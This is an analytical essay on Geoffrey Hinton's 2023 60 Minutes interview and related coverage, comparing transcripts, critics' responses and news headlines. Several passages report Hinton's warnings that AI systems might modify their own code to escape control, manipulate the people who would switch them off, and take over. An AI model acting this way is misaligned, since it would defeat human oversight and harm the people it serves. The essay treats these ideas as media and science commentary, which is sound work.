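### The two texts and the running order

CBS updated the transcript on its website in 2024. Two copies keep the October 2023 wording. Coconote's *Exploring AI with Jeffrey Hinton* is a machine transcript, and Amara's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton* is a set of timed subtitles that stops after nine and a half minutes. Comparing them with the updated version shows four substantive changes.

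| Passage | October 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Begins "Hinton believes" | Adds "As we first reported last year" |
| Google's London laboratory | First shown "this past April" | First shown "last year" |
| Hinton's age | At 75, he "recently retired" | At 76, he "is retired" |
| Google's chatbot, Bard | "Which we met last spring" | "Which we met last year" |

These changes only update the dates, and Hinton's answers are the same in both versions. The 2024 text still introduces him as a Turing Award winner and does not mention the Nobel Prize, so CBS probably revised it before he won the prize that October. The machine transcript also has errors, such as Pelley asking what to do if AI systems become "benevolent" when he said "malevolent".

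The subtitles also show how long each part lasts.

| Start | Part | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Pelley's introduction | 48 s |
| 0:48 | Short questions on understanding and consciousness | 52 s |
| 1:40 | Edinburgh and the Turing Award | 72 s |
| 2:52 | Soccer robots | 45 s |
| 3:37 | How a neural network learns | 36 s |
| 4:13 | Comparison with the brain, and what nobody understands | 70 s |
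| 5:23 | Self-modifying code and manipulation | 49 s |
| 6:12 | Hinton's family and retirement | 85 s |
| 7:37 | Bard's short story | 41 s |
| 8:18 | Whether chatbots are only autocomplete | 34 s |
| 8:52 | The riddle, medicine, risks, takeover, Oppenheimer and the closing statement | 260 s |

### Seven questions in 52 seconds

Pelley first asks whether humanity knows what it is doing. Hinton answers no and says that for the first time "we may have things more intelligent than us". Pelley then asks whether AI systems can understand, whether they are intelligent, and whether they have experiences of their own and can make decisions based on them. Hinton answers yes each time, adding to the last answer "in the same sense as people do". He thinks the systems are probably not conscious, because they don't have much self-awareness at present, but that they will be in time. Less than a minute after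 saying "may", Hinton says "Yeah" when Pelley concludes that human beings will be the second most intelligent beings on the planet.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the broadcast by inserting his own remarks into the transcript, as if he had taken part in the interview. In *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, quotes these remarks and replies to them. Marcus thought Hinton had contradicted himself, and asked how AI systems could have experiences in the same sense as people and not be conscious. Downes replied that a fly has experiences through activity in its neurons, as a person does, but most people would not call a fly conscious.

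Hinton did not necessarily contradict himself, because he said that the systems were not conscious "in that sense", meaning that they lacked self-awareness. But Pelley did not ask what he meant by an experience. Pelley's question had also covered both experiences and decisions, so Hinton's reply, "In the same sense as people do", might apply to either. In May, Hinton had told both public television interviewers that talk of consciousness only confused the issue. On 60 Minutes he answered the question, and viewers heard a firm prediction of conscious machines without a definition of consciousness.

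Pelley had heard a different view six months earlier. In *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, his CBS News report on Google of 16 April, Google executive James Manyika told him that chatbots sometimes behave as if somebody were behind them because they have learned from human writing. "There's nobody there," Manyika said. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's DeepMind laboratory, thought AI might one day be self-aware but definitely was not yet. The October report used footage from April but left out both men.

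Pelley next describes Hinton's graduate work in Edinburgh and calls the AI that Hinton set in motion "an accident born of a failure". Hinton had wanted to understand the human brain, and the software was only a tool for that. When Pelley asks when he realised that he was right about neural networks and nearly everyone else was wrong, Hinton says, "I always thought I was right." Marcus objected that Hinton was declaring victory too early and that the programme should at least have acknowledged another side. He had a point, because the segment shows a photograph of Yann LeCun with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but Pelley does not mention that LeCun completely disagreed with Hinton about machines taking over.

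### The soccer robots

Pelley explains machine learning with film from his April report, in which small humanoid robots play soccer at DeepMind. He says that Hinton was not involved in the project and that nobody programmed the robots to play: "They were told to score. They had to learn how on their own."

The engineers gave the robots much more help than that. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes the training. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the program got higher rewards when it did better. They first trained two skills separately, getting up from the ground and scoring against an untrained opponent, then combined them in one program that practised against earlier copies of itself. They also added some smaller rewards to guide the learning, and pushed the program towards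 a way of getting up that engineers had written by hand.

Haarnoja and colleagues needed this help because when they tried to train the whole game from scratch, the player either rolled along the ground or learned to stay upright but not to score. They did all the training in a simulation, then loaded the finished program onto real robots, which played on a pitch five metres by four.

Pelley was right that nobody had programmed the tactics. In all ten trials in which a stationary opponent had the ball, the robot first walked to a position between the ball and its own goal. Some teams in robot soccer competitions program that defence by hand. The robot also found ways of moving that the engineers would have struggled to script, such as spinning on the corner of one foot. It walked 181% faster than it did with the standard hand-written program.

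In April, Pelley said that engineers used motion capture to teach the AI program to move like a human. He may have been describing a related project with simulated players, because Haarnoja and colleagues describe using motion capture to track the robots and the ball during play. In October he left out the remark, which had been the only indication that people had taught the players anything.

### How the narration explains learning

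Pelley then explains in general terms how AI learns. He says Hinton and his collaborators created software in layers. When the robot scores, a message goes back down through all the layers that "that pathway was right", and a message also goes down when an answer is wrong. Correct connections get stronger, wrong ones get weaker, and "by trial and error, the machine teaches itself".

Pelley's explanation blends reinforcement learning, a way of getting feedback, with backpropagation, a way of using feedback to adjust a network. The robots needed both, so his explanation is roughly right for them. The reward indicated how well a stretch of play had gone, the learning algorithm turned that into a measure of error, and backpropagation calculated how to change each connection.

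The soccer robot example is misleading as an account of AI in general, and especially of chatbots, the systems that had alarmed Hinton. When a language model learns to predict the next word, the text supplies the correct answer every time. After a goal, a soccer robot gets only a number indicating that something it did with its 20 joints over the last several seconds was worth repeating. Companies do use rewards to train chatbots, but only after the models have acquired most of their knowledge.

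Backpropagation also gives much more detailed feedback than "right" or "wrong", and it spreads the correction across connections rather than assigning it to a single "pathway". Suppose a node receives the value 1 over each of two connections, with strengths of 0.8 and −0.3, so its output is 0.5. If the output should have been 0.7, backpropagation indicates that both strengths should increase equally. Adding 0.1 to each gives 0.9 and −0.2, which add up to 0.7. The first connection grows stronger even though it helped produce a wrong answer.

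Viewers did get the main point, that a network learns by changing its connections and that no programmer chooses their strengths. Hinton explains this better himself about a minute later. After again comparing a chatbot's connections with the brain's, he says that people don't know what goes on inside a complicated network any more than they know what goes on in a brain. Pelley objects that it was designed by people. "No, it wasn't," Hinton replies. He says people designed the learning algorithm, which he compares to designing the principle of evolution. When the algorithm interacts with data, it produces networks that are good at doing things in ways nobody really understands.

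Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had also compared AI to the brain in April. When Pelley asked why Google had "turned it loose on society" without fully understanding it, Pichai said that he didn't think people fully understood the human mind either. Emily Bender, a computational linguist who had written the "stochastic parrots" paper with Timnit Gebru and others, called this a "rhetorical sleight of hand", according to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023). She pointed out that companies do not release human minds on the public. Her objection works against Pichai, who was defending a product, but not against Hinton, who was giving a reason to worry.

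### Escaping control

Pelley next asks about AI systems that write and run their own computer code. Hinton calls this "a serious worry" and says that systems might escape control by writing code to modify themselves. He does not explain how. A chatbot cannot change its connection strengths just by talking, so it would need access to the computers that store them, or to others on which it could train a new version. Marcus agreed that people should worry about AI writing code, but thought that systems might also escape control because they made mistakes and did not know what they were doing.

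Pelley then asks about people who say that if the systems become malevolent, "just turn them off". Meredith Whittaker had raised a similar objection in May, saying that people could unplug the servers. Hinton answers that the systems will be able to manipulate people because they will have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. He had used the same example at EmTech Digital in May, where he added that machines could get people to pull levers for them. He leaves out that point here, so viewers have to infer that a system could persuade the person who would turn it off.

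Marcus thought Hinton was "totally right" about manipulation. He wrote that a system that did not understand Machiavelli could still manipulate people if it repeated the right bits of text. Someone can therefore accept this danger while rejecting everything Hinton said about understanding in the first minute.

### The father and the beetles

Hinton says of manipulation that the machines will "know how to do it". Pelley uses a pun on the phrase to change the subject abruptly, saying that know-how "of the human kind" runs in Hinton's family. Hinton's ancestors include George Boole, whose mathematics underlies computing, and George Everest, the surveyor for whom the mountain is named. Pelley then says that as a boy Hinton could never climb "the peak of expectations raised by a domineering father".

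Hinton recalls that as he left for school, his father used to tell him to "get in there pitching" and say that when Hinton was twice his father's age, he might be half as good. His father was an authority on beetles and "knew a lot more about beetles than he knew about people". After he died, the family found his university study lined with boxes of papers on different kinds of beetle. Near the door was a slightly smaller box labelled "Not insects", which held everything about the family. When Pelley asks whether he had felt this as a child, Hinton says, "A bit, yes."

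These stories are the most memorable part of the segment, and none of the May interviews had room for anything like them. They take up 85 seconds, about as long as the explanation of learning and the discussion of escaping control combined. They also come at an awkward point. Hinton had just claimed that machines would talk people out of switching them off, and the segment turned to Mount Everest without a follow-up question about how or why. The passage ends with his ten happy years at Google and his remark that he now has more academic citations than his father.

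### Bard's six-word story

Pelley says some of Hinton's research led to chatbots like Bard, and the segment then shows more footage from April. "We asked Bard to write a story from six words," he says, and reads them: "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn." Bard wrote about a man whose wife could not conceive and a stranger who took the shoes after a miscarriage. "I am rarely speechless," Pelley says. "I don't know what to make of this."

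Marcus was speechless for another reason. He pointed out that the six words are a very old story, sometimes attributed to Hemingway, with about 21 million Google hits, and he was "floored" that Pelley had not checked whether it was original. Downes answered that the six words were probably the prompt, not Bard's story. The April transcript shows that Downes was right. In it, Pelley calls the words "a famous six word short story, often attributed to Hemingway" and says the only instruction was to finish it. He left out Hemingway in October, which made Marcus's mistake easy to make.

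Part of Marcus's complaint is still right after the correction. So many people have written about those six words, and continued them, that Bard had very likely trained on much of that writing. Nobody on the programme checked how much of the story's plot was new, so the story is poor evidence of invention, even though Pelley found it moving.

The same film also led to opposite conclusions in the two reports. In April, Pelley asked "How is this possible?" and Manyika explained that Bard predicts likely words, just as most Americans would follow "peanut butter and" with "jelly". He added that there was nobody there. In October, the film led to Hinton's argument that a machine must understand sentences to predict the next word. In the April report, Pichai had described two views, one that chatbots were just algorithms repeating what they had seen online and another that they were starting to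 create, reason and plan. Hinton dismissed the first view as "crazy" in October, and nobody in that report defended it.

### The Bengali claim

By October, Pelley's April report had drawn heavy criticism, mostly for his statement that a Google program had adapted "on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". Manyika then said that with very little prompting in Bengali, the program could translate "all of Bengali".

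The program was PaLM, the model behind Bard, and its training text did include Bengali. Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, found this in a paper by Google researchers. BuzzFeed News reported that Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data, and The Daily Beast put the amount at about 194 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. The two figures are consistent, implying a total of about 750 billion tokens. Even if every Bengali word took four tokens, the training data contained more than 48 million Bengali words, which would take a person over a year to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

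Google replied that it had never claimed otherwise. Its spokesman told BuzzFeed News that the company had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or answer questions. Pichai had said in 2022 that the model's training included no matching sentences in Bengali and English. If so, it had learned how the two languages correspond from separate texts in each, which is impressive but quite different from learning a language absent from its training data. Bender still objected to the phrase "all of Bengali" and asked how anyone had tested that claim.

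Pelley's sentence, part of CBS's narration, was therefore false, but Manyika's on-screen remarks did not contain the error. Melanie Mitchell (no relation to Margaret), an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested the report as a case study in "how *not* to cover AI". CBS did not respond on the record to BuzzFeed News, but it confirmed to The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM. Pelley's sentence is still in the transcript on CBS's website. The report was also in the 9 July edition, according to CBS News' *7/9/2023* (2023).

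Pelley did not repeat the Bengali claim in his report on Hinton. But about a tenth of that report covers the robots and Bard, and this material repeats the April report's usual description of AI as a machine that teaches itself and amazes its makers. CBS's *Public Affairs Broadcasts* (2023), the network's record of the October broadcast, directs readers to the April report without noting any problem with it.

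### The house-painting riddle

Hinton accepted that chatbots are "just trying to predict the next word" but argued that "you have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately". Marcus called this false, because a program with a large enough database could do "a half decent job" by finding the most similar sentence and copying what came next. He granted that language models do more than look things up. The two men were partly talking about different standards of accuracy. Copying works when somebody has already written something similar, but most long sentences are new, and a program that predicts those well must have learned something more general. Hinton and Marcus disagreed about how much more general it is.

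To support his argument, Hinton gives GPT-4 a riddle. In the riddle, the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. He asks what he should do if he wants all the rooms to be white in two years. He mistypes the riddle the first time and blames the computer. Pelley finds this "sort of reassuring".

White rooms can stay as they are, and so can yellow rooms, which will turn white within a year, before the two-year deadline. Blue rooms will not change, so Hinton must paint them. GPT-4 began its answer within a second and got all of this right. It added that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources, and warned that the colour might be off when the yellow faded. "Oh! I didn't even think of that!" Hinton said.

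He seems surprised by the warning, which was probably the weakest part of the answer. Any yellow paint under a new white coat would be hidden, and it would be turning white anyway. A person might have meant that the two whites would not match, but it is hard to see why fading would make that worse. GPT-4 may have produced a remark that sounds like a decorator's advice without working out whether it made sense here.

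The riddle does show that GPT-4 could solve a problem of this kind, which is more than some critics would have expected of an autocomplete program, but it doesn't show how often. If GPT-4 solved only one such riddle in five, it would still have a 20% chance of passing a single test and a 67% chance of solving at least one out of five. Pelley does not report whether Hinton tried others. Changing the details would have made a better test. If yellow paint took three years to fade, the yellow rooms would need painting too, and a model that still left them alone would have been following the usual pattern of such puzzles without working out the times.

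Marcus accused Pelley and Hinton of confirmation bias for showing a success and none of the failures researchers had published. One of his examples was a chatbot's answer that two pounds of feathers weighed less than one pound of bricks. Downes replied that it was remarkable for the systems to get anything right, and that nobody stops calling a chess champion intelligent after a lost game. That is a fair defence of the word "intelligent", but people trust a chess champion because of thousands of other games, and the segment showed viewers only one test of GPT-4.

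Two months before the broadcast, *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) introduced a more demanding test of 21 varied reasoning problems. Arkoudas found GPT-4 a real improvement on its predecessor but still saw good reason to be highly sceptical that it could reason. His 21 problems do not justify his title, just as Hinton's one problem does not justify saying that GPT-4 "definitely understands". GPT-4 plainly reasoned in some cases and failed to in others.

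Hinton himself supplied a counterexample in a CBS interview in May 2025. He asked GPT-4 how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. GPT-4 got it wrong. The answer is one, because the two sisters are Sally and one other girl. Business Today's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says he trusts OpenAI’s GPT-4 chatbot* (2025) quotes him as saying, "I tend to believe what it says, even though I should probably be suspicious."

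Marcus's deeper objection is that a system's success does not reveal how it succeeded. His later essay *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* disputes Hinton's claim that neural networks store no text, only weights. The New York Times had shown in its lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT could reproduce long stretches of its articles from short prompts. Both men were right, because a network can hold a passage almost word for word in its connection weights. A correct answer may therefore come from memory, reasoning or both, which is why researchers prefer to test systems on new problems and many variations of each.

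In the segment, Hinton does not state outright how GPT-4 compares with people at reasoning. CBS News' *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, published alongside the segment, reports that he thought AI could reason, "though not as well as humans". On air he predicts that "in five years' time it may well be able to reason better than us". The 2024 text repeats these words without a date, but the five years run from 2023 to 2028 and have not yet passed.

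### Medicine and the immediate risks

Hinton's example of a benefit is health care. He says AI is already comparable with radiologists at understanding medical images and is already designing drugs. "I like that area," he adds, because he expects AI to do almost entirely good there.

Marcus wanted Pelley to ask about Hinton's 2016 statement that it was obvious people should stop training radiologists. Seven years later, Marcus wrote, machines had replaced none of them. Downes answered that American regulators had cleared almost 400 AI programs for radiology by January 2023. Hinton told Pelley only that AI could read images about as well as a radiologist, which is consistent with both facts. In 2016 he had wrongly assumed that a profession would disappear once a machine could do one of its main tasks. A question about that mistake would have been useful, because he had just made another prediction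 about machines overtaking people.

Marcus objected that AI had so far produced only candidate drugs, none proven to work. Downes noted that the first drug designed entirely by AI had entered human trials that June. Hinton's claim was defensible because he had said only that AI was designing drugs, but many viewers would not have noticed the difference between designing a drug and having one that doctors prescribe.

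When Pelley asks about risks, Hinton describes a whole class of people who are unemployed and "not valued much" because machines now do what they used to do. Pelley lists Hinton's other immediate worries in one sentence of narration: fake news, unintended bias in employment and policing, and autonomous battlefield robots. Gebru, Mitchell and Whittaker had complained in May that the existential threat drew attention away from harms like these. CBS included them, but Hinton explains only unemployment on screen.

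### "They might take over"

Pelley asks for a path forward that ensures safety. Hinton says he can't see one that guarantees safety. He explains that people normally get something wrong the first time they deal with it, and "we can't afford to get it wrong with these things". Pelley asks why not.

"Well, because they might take over," Hinton says. He agrees that he means take over from humanity, and calls this a possibility. Pelley then asks why machines would want to. Hinton replies that he is not saying it will happen. He says it would be great if people could stop machines from ever wanting to, but it's not clear that people can.

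That does not answer Pelley. In May, Hinton had explained to Geoff Bennett that a system able to create its own sub-goals would soon find that more control helped with almost any goal. Either he did not repeat this to Pelley or the producers cut it. Without it, the segment gave viewers no reason to think that a machine would seek power. Pelley's words "malevolent" and "want" suggested a machine with ill will towards people, which Hinton's argument does not require.

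Pelley could have returned here to the soccer robots, which he had shown ten minutes earlier as proof that machines can learn. The engineers rewarded the robots for scoring and for preventing goals, and the robots learned on their own to stand between the opponent and the goal. This is a small, harmless example of an intermediate aim that nobody wrote into the program.

Marcus was much more worried about people misusing AI than about machines wanting to take over, but he agreed that nobody could fully rule out a takeover and called that "really sobering."

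### Oppenheimer and the closing statement

In his closing narration, Pelley reports that Hinton has no regrets and that he recommends government regulation, a world treaty to ban military robots, and experiments to understand AI. Hinton had also recommended such experiments to Hari Sreenivasan in May. The experiments are a partial answer to Hinton's point about getting new things wrong the first time, though Pelley does not make the connection.

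Pelley continues, "He reminded us of Robert Oppenheimer," who, he says, campaigned against the hydrogen bomb after inventing the atomic bomb and "found the world beyond his control". The sentence could mean that Hinton brought up Oppenheimer or that Pelley thought the two men were alike. Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer to justify working on dangerous technology, but Pelley instead presents him as a scientist who turned against what his work had led to.

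The parallel is loose. Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb but did not invent it alone, just as Hinton did not invent AI alone. Oppenheimer also opposed building the hydrogen bomb, whereas Hinton had told Bennett in May that it would be a big mistake to stop developing AI.

The segment ends with Hinton saying that people may look back on this time as a turning point, when humanity had to decide "whether to develop these things further" and how to protect itself if it did. His main message is that there is "enormous uncertainty" about what will happen next. He adds that "these things do understand," and that people therefore need to think hard about what will happen next, "and we just don't know." He expresses no doubt that the chatbots of 2023 already understood what they were saying, the claim that Marcus and others disputed most.

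The article that CBS published alongside the segment includes a more cheerful remark that did not air. Hinton said people should feel "quite a lot of awe" about AI and "a little tiny bit of dread".

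## Which lines the networks put first

CBS titled its 60 Minutes video with Hinton's warning that AI "might take over" rather than his more cheerful remark about "awe" and "a little tiny bit of dread". Each broadcaster had to choose a lead line, the words it puts first in a headline, clip title, spoken introduction or opening sentence. People scrolling through a news site may read only that line. A clip title can also stay with the video for years after the broadcast.

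| Where | Lead line | Did Hinton say it? | Question he was answering | Qualification lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, second sentence | He "now regretted his work" | Not in those words | Unknown; the BBC took it from the Times | Only a part of him did |
| BBC, third sentence | Some dangers are "quite scary" | Yes | Not reported | None |
| CNN, spoken introduction | AI is "quickly becoming smarter than humans" | Nearly; minutes later he said "getting smarter than us" | What regulation should look like | Chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people |
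| Korn, CNN headline | He "decided he had to 'blow the whistle'" | Partly | What regulation should look like | "Sort of" |
| CNN, clip title | AI "could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it" | Not the word "kill" | How AI could kill humans, and what to do about it | Only if AI gets "much smarter than us" |
| PBS News Hour, clip title | "Dangers technology poses to society" | A summary | The whole interview | AI's many good uses |
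| Amanpour and Company, spoken introduction | The threat "might be even more urgent than climate change" | To Reuters, not on the programme | Not reported | Climate change is "a huge risk too" |
| Amanpour and Company, page title | The "existential threat" of AI | Yes | Why the new systems are such a leap | He called it a "chance" |
| 60 Minutes, spoken introduction | There is "a chance the machines could take over" | Nearly | Why people can't afford to get AI wrong | None |
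| 60 Minutes, clip title | AI "might take over" one day "if it isn't developed responsibly" | Only "might take over" | Why people can't afford to get AI wrong | He saw no path that guarantees safety |

Most of these lines are fair. The titles often use the word "dangers", which Hinton himself had used when he tweeted that he left Google to talk about the dangers of AI. CNN's heading for Tapper's programme added the word "looming". The Amanpour and Company line was the most exact, because "existential threat" was Hinton's name for his main worry. When Sreenivasan asked about white-collar jobs, Hinton moved the conversation to what he called "a very different threat".

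The BBC applied "quite scary" only to "some of the dangers". British readers would probably take the phrase to mean "fairly scary" and Americans "very scary". The BBC's next paragraph gives Hinton's view that, as far as he could tell, chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people.

Other outlets used the BBC interview less carefully. On Tuesday Fortune opened an article with a "nightmare scenario" in which "chatbots like ChatGPT begin to seek power". Hinton had described this to the BBC as "just a kind of worst-case scenario" involving robots, not chatbots. Readers who used ChatGPT at work could have thought he meant that program.

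In his introduction to the 60 Minutes segment, Pelley tells viewers that AI systems "may be more intelligent than we know", according to the subtitles on Amara. Hinton says in the segment that they may become more intelligent than people and that nobody fully understands how they work, but he does not say that they are already more intelligent than anyone has noticed.

### "Blow the whistle" and "kill humans"

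Hinton told Tapper that he was not an expert on regulation and wanted to "sort of blow the whistle." Korn opened the CNN article by reporting that Hinton "decided he had to 'blow the whistle'" on the technology he helped develop.

Leaving out "sort of" does little harm, because Korn quotes it in her next paragraph. The change from wanting to having to is more serious, because Hinton told Tapper what he wanted people to hear, while Korn describes a man whose conscience forced him to act. Her headline also presents the article as an explanation of why he made the decision, though Tapper never asked him why. An editor may have written the headline, but Korn's first sentence uses the same words.

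Korn also leaves out Hinton's statement that he isn't an expert on regulation. On air, his line about blowing the whistle was partly an apology for having no answer, but without the question or the disclaimer it sounds like a declaration. Her article does end with his admission that he had no solution, so readers who finished it got a fairly accurate idea of how little he was offering.

CNN gave a 78-second clip of the interview a much more alarming title, in which Hinton warns that AI "could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it". The title appears on the page of CNN's first article about the resignation, in a copy that the reference site Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026. CNN last updated the article on the morning of 3 May 2023 but could have changed the clip's title later. Tapper's first two questions and most of Hinton's answers to them match the two halves of the title, and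 would fill 78 seconds at an ordinary talking speed.

The word "kill" came from Tapper's question, and Hinton answered by talking about manipulation. The second half of the title, "no way to stop it", is closer to what he said, but it could refer to either of two statements. He told Tapper that it was not clear people could solve the problem of controlling AI, and that he did not think they could stop progress in the field.

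Hinton said similar things elsewhere, starting in March, when he told CBS that human extinction was "not inconceivable". According to the AP report in Fortune, he talked to MIT Technology Review about robots built to kill. On NewsHour, three days after the CNN interview, he said some defence departments would like AI to "kill people of a particular kind", according to Bennett and Cuevas's transcript. But these last two remarks were about weapons doing what their owners want, whereas Tapper was asking about machines that might kill people for reasons of their own.

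He was more direct on Canadian radio. Goodyear's *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"* quotes him as saying it was "conceivable" that advanced intelligence could take over and "it would mean the end of people". MIT Sloan reported that at EmTech Digital, the day after he spoke to Tapper, he said humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". CNN's title is therefore a poor report of what he told the network, though it is a reasonable guess at what he believed. "Could lead to the end of humanity" would have been just as frightening and closer to his own words.

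### Regret, from May to October

In its second sentence, the BBC reported that Hinton announced his resignation in a statement to the Times, "saying he now regretted his work". Metz wrote that only a part of Hinton regretted his life's work. This was a paraphrase, so nobody who wasn't in the Toronto dining room with them can check exactly what Hinton said about regret. The words Metz quoted on the subject were Hinton's "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

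Over the next few weeks, outlets differed in how much regret they attributed to Hinton. Prakash's article for Fortune (2023) said he regretted "the work he has devoted his life to", omitting the qualifier "a part of him". Popular Science kept that qualifier in a one-sentence subheading. A week later Daniel (2023), in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, wrote that Hinton regretted "much of his work". The Times's own podcast, The Daily, attributed less regret to him in the title of its 30 May episode, *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets* (2023).

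Near the end of the October 60 Minutes segment, Pelley says that Hinton "has no regrets because of AI's potential for good". The article CBS News published with it qualifies this with "in part because". U of T News' *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* (2023) reported the same thing three days after the broadcast, so the line predates CBS's 2024 update of the segment. The New Yorker writer who profiled Hinton also said, on a WNYC Studios radio programme, that Hinton "doesn't regret what he did".

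Pelley was paraphrasing too, which makes it hard to know how far Hinton had changed his mind. Hinton may have meant different things by regret, since a scientist might be sorry about what AI could become and still make the same choices again. However, the reasons he gave in May and October are quite different. When he said in May that "somebody else would have," he was giving what he himself called an excuse, accepting that the result may be bad and denying only that he made much difference. The October reason, AI's potential for good, is a justification because it implies that the work may have been worth doing. He could have given that reason in May as well, since he told Bennett then how useful AI would be in medicine.

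The BBC reported Hinton's regret in its second sentence, while Pelley said Hinton had no regrets in narration shortly before the end of a 13-minute report. The CBS article acknowledges the impression left by earlier coverage, saying that "it would be easy to assume" Hinton regretted his part in AI, but does not mention that he had told the Times something similar.

### More urgent than climate change

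Christiane Amanpour introduced Hinton on 9 May as a guest who believed that the threat of AI "might be even more urgent than climate change, if you can imagine that". Hinton did not compare the two threats in the interview that followed, and his interviewer, Sreenivasan, did not ask him to. The comparison comes from an interview Hinton gave to Reuters on 5 May, the same day he spoke to NewsHour.

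In Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), Hinton said he "wouldn't like to devalue climate change" or tell people not to worry about it, but he thought AI "might end up being more urgent". He said it was very easy to recommend what to do about climate change, because people could stop burning carbon and eventually things would be okay, but with AI it was "not at all clear what you should do".

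Hinton's claim that AI might be more urgent than climate change concerns how soon people need to act, not the size of the problem. A gas leak is more urgent than a crumbling foundation, even if the foundation will cost more to repair. Hinton's reason was that nobody knew the remedy for AI, which is a good argument for starting research early but does not show that AI would do more damage. The comparison is also a little unfair to climate policy, because recommending that people stop burning carbon is easy, but getting them to do it has been extremely hard.

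Daniel's headline in Fortune on 8 May nevertheless called AI "a bigger threat than climate change". Daniel then wrote that "even the threat of climate change doesn't compare to A.I.", directly above Hinton's statement that he does not want to devalue climate change. Fortune (2023) used the stronger wording again in October, when a photo caption in an article about the 60 Minutes interview described Hinton as calling AI a bigger threat to humans than climate change.

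Amanpour was more faithful to Hinton than Fortune was, since she kept both "might" and "urgent". She left out his concern about climate change and his reason for comparing it with AI, and her phrase "if you can imagine that" made the comparison sound more outlandish. The programme also had an item that day on Swiss women campaigning over climate policy, so the comparison was probably a convenient transition between guests. When Hinton himself mentioned climate change, he said AI would be "tremendously useful" in understanding it and expected AI to help design more efficient solar cells.

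### "If it isn't developed responsibly"

CBS titled its video of the October segment *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly*. Hinton said "they might take over", but nobody in the CBS News transcript uses the word "responsibly" or attaches that condition. He also told Pelley, "I can't see a path that guarantees safety."

Most readers would conclude from the title that AI will be safe as long as companies behave well, which Hinton refused to say. The title does not strictly imply that responsible development would prevent a takeover, but people usually hear "if" as "only if". A child who may have dessert if she finishes her peas will assume that there is no dessert otherwise. CBS's description, just below the title, begins, "There's no guaranteed path to safety".

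CNN had made Hinton's warning more violent, but CBS made it more reassuring by adding a condition. The condition also shifts attention from the technology to its developers, although Hinton thought even careful developers might fail. Bennett had added a similar condition in May, when he introduced Hinton's worries about what AI could lead to "unchecked". Later in that interview, Hinton said he didn't know whether there was any coming back once AI was more intelligent than people.

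CBS may have been trying to summarise Hinton's recommendations at the end of the segment, such as government regulation. Hinton clearly thought responsible development would improve the odds, and a title saying so would have been accurate. CBS's title instead presents responsible development as a way to avoid the danger rather than reduce it.

CBS kept the title when 60 Minutes repeated the segment in June 2024. CBS News also used a neutral title, *Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of artificial intelligence*, with the same description. The title of the later 60 Minutes archive version omits the condition and gives only Hinton's name, his nickname and the programme's name.

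### What seldom came first

Pelley's introduction is the only lead line in the table that mentions AI's benefits. He tells viewers that Hinton "believes that AI will do enormous good" before turning to the warning. Hinton had talked about benefits in nearly all the May interviews, often citing medicine, but not on CNN, where Tapper did not ask about them.

The BBC reported Hinton's view that AI would bring many more benefits than risks in the shorter term, but only in the 24th of 35 paragraphs. The passage comes under the subheading "We need to take a step back", which quotes Yoshua Bengio's reason for signing the pause letter. Hinton says almost the opposite in the passage: "I don't think we should stop developing this stuff". A reader skimming the article could easily attribute Bengio's words to Hinton.

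Hinton's opposition to a pause did not lead any of the television coverage. Reuters quoted him calling a pause "utterly unrealistic", but put this well below the climate comparison. Daniel mentioned it only near the end, quoting a tweet of 5 May in which Hinton wrote that there was "so much possible benefit" that development should continue, with comparable resources for safety. WNYC Studios was an exception among broadcasters, titling its radio programme with Hinton's phrase "It's Far Too Late" to stop AI. The title reflects his view that stopping was impossible, but omits his view that it would be a mistake.

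Hinton's uncertainty was slightly more prominent in print. The CBS article quotes him in its fourth paragraph as saying that his "main message" was the "enormous uncertainty about what's gonna happen next". In the same answer, Hinton said people may look back on this as "a kind of turning point", but U of T News left out the "may" and stated in its headline that humanity was at a turning point.

### What a short title has to leave out

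A title of a dozen words cannot cover an interview, so an editor has to select. Leading with the danger was a reasonable choice. Technology companies were already telling the public about the benefits of AI, and Hinton was newsworthy because he was one of its inventors and was frightened of it. He also emphasized the danger himself. On NewsHour he listed several risks and then named the one he wanted to talk about, and on Amanpour and Company he called superintelligence taking control "the main thing I'm talking about".

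Most titles also kept some of his caution. CNN used "could" and "might", CBS used "might", and Amanpour used "might be". Fortune's "is a bigger threat" was the clearest exception.

The need for brevity explains what editors left out, but not the words they changed or added, because the accurate wording was often as short or shorter. Hinton talked to Tapper about machines "taking over", and "take over" is two characters shorter than "kill humans". "Wants to" is about half as long as "decided he had to". In Fortune's headline, "may be more urgent than" would have taken up the same space as "is a bigger threat than". The BBC, though, would have needed one more word, "partly", to describe the regret accurately. CBS could have made its title shorter and more accurate by deleting the condition.

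## From news item to prime-time feature

Besides the titles, editors chose how long to prepare, where in the programme to put Hinton and whom else to put on air. Those choices changed much more between May and October than his argument did.

| Programme | Peg | Time since his resignation became news | How other views came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News | His resignation | Same day | The written report quoted Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter |
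| CNN, The Lead | His resignation | 1 day | Tapper asked about Timnit Gebru and played a clip of Steve Wozniak |
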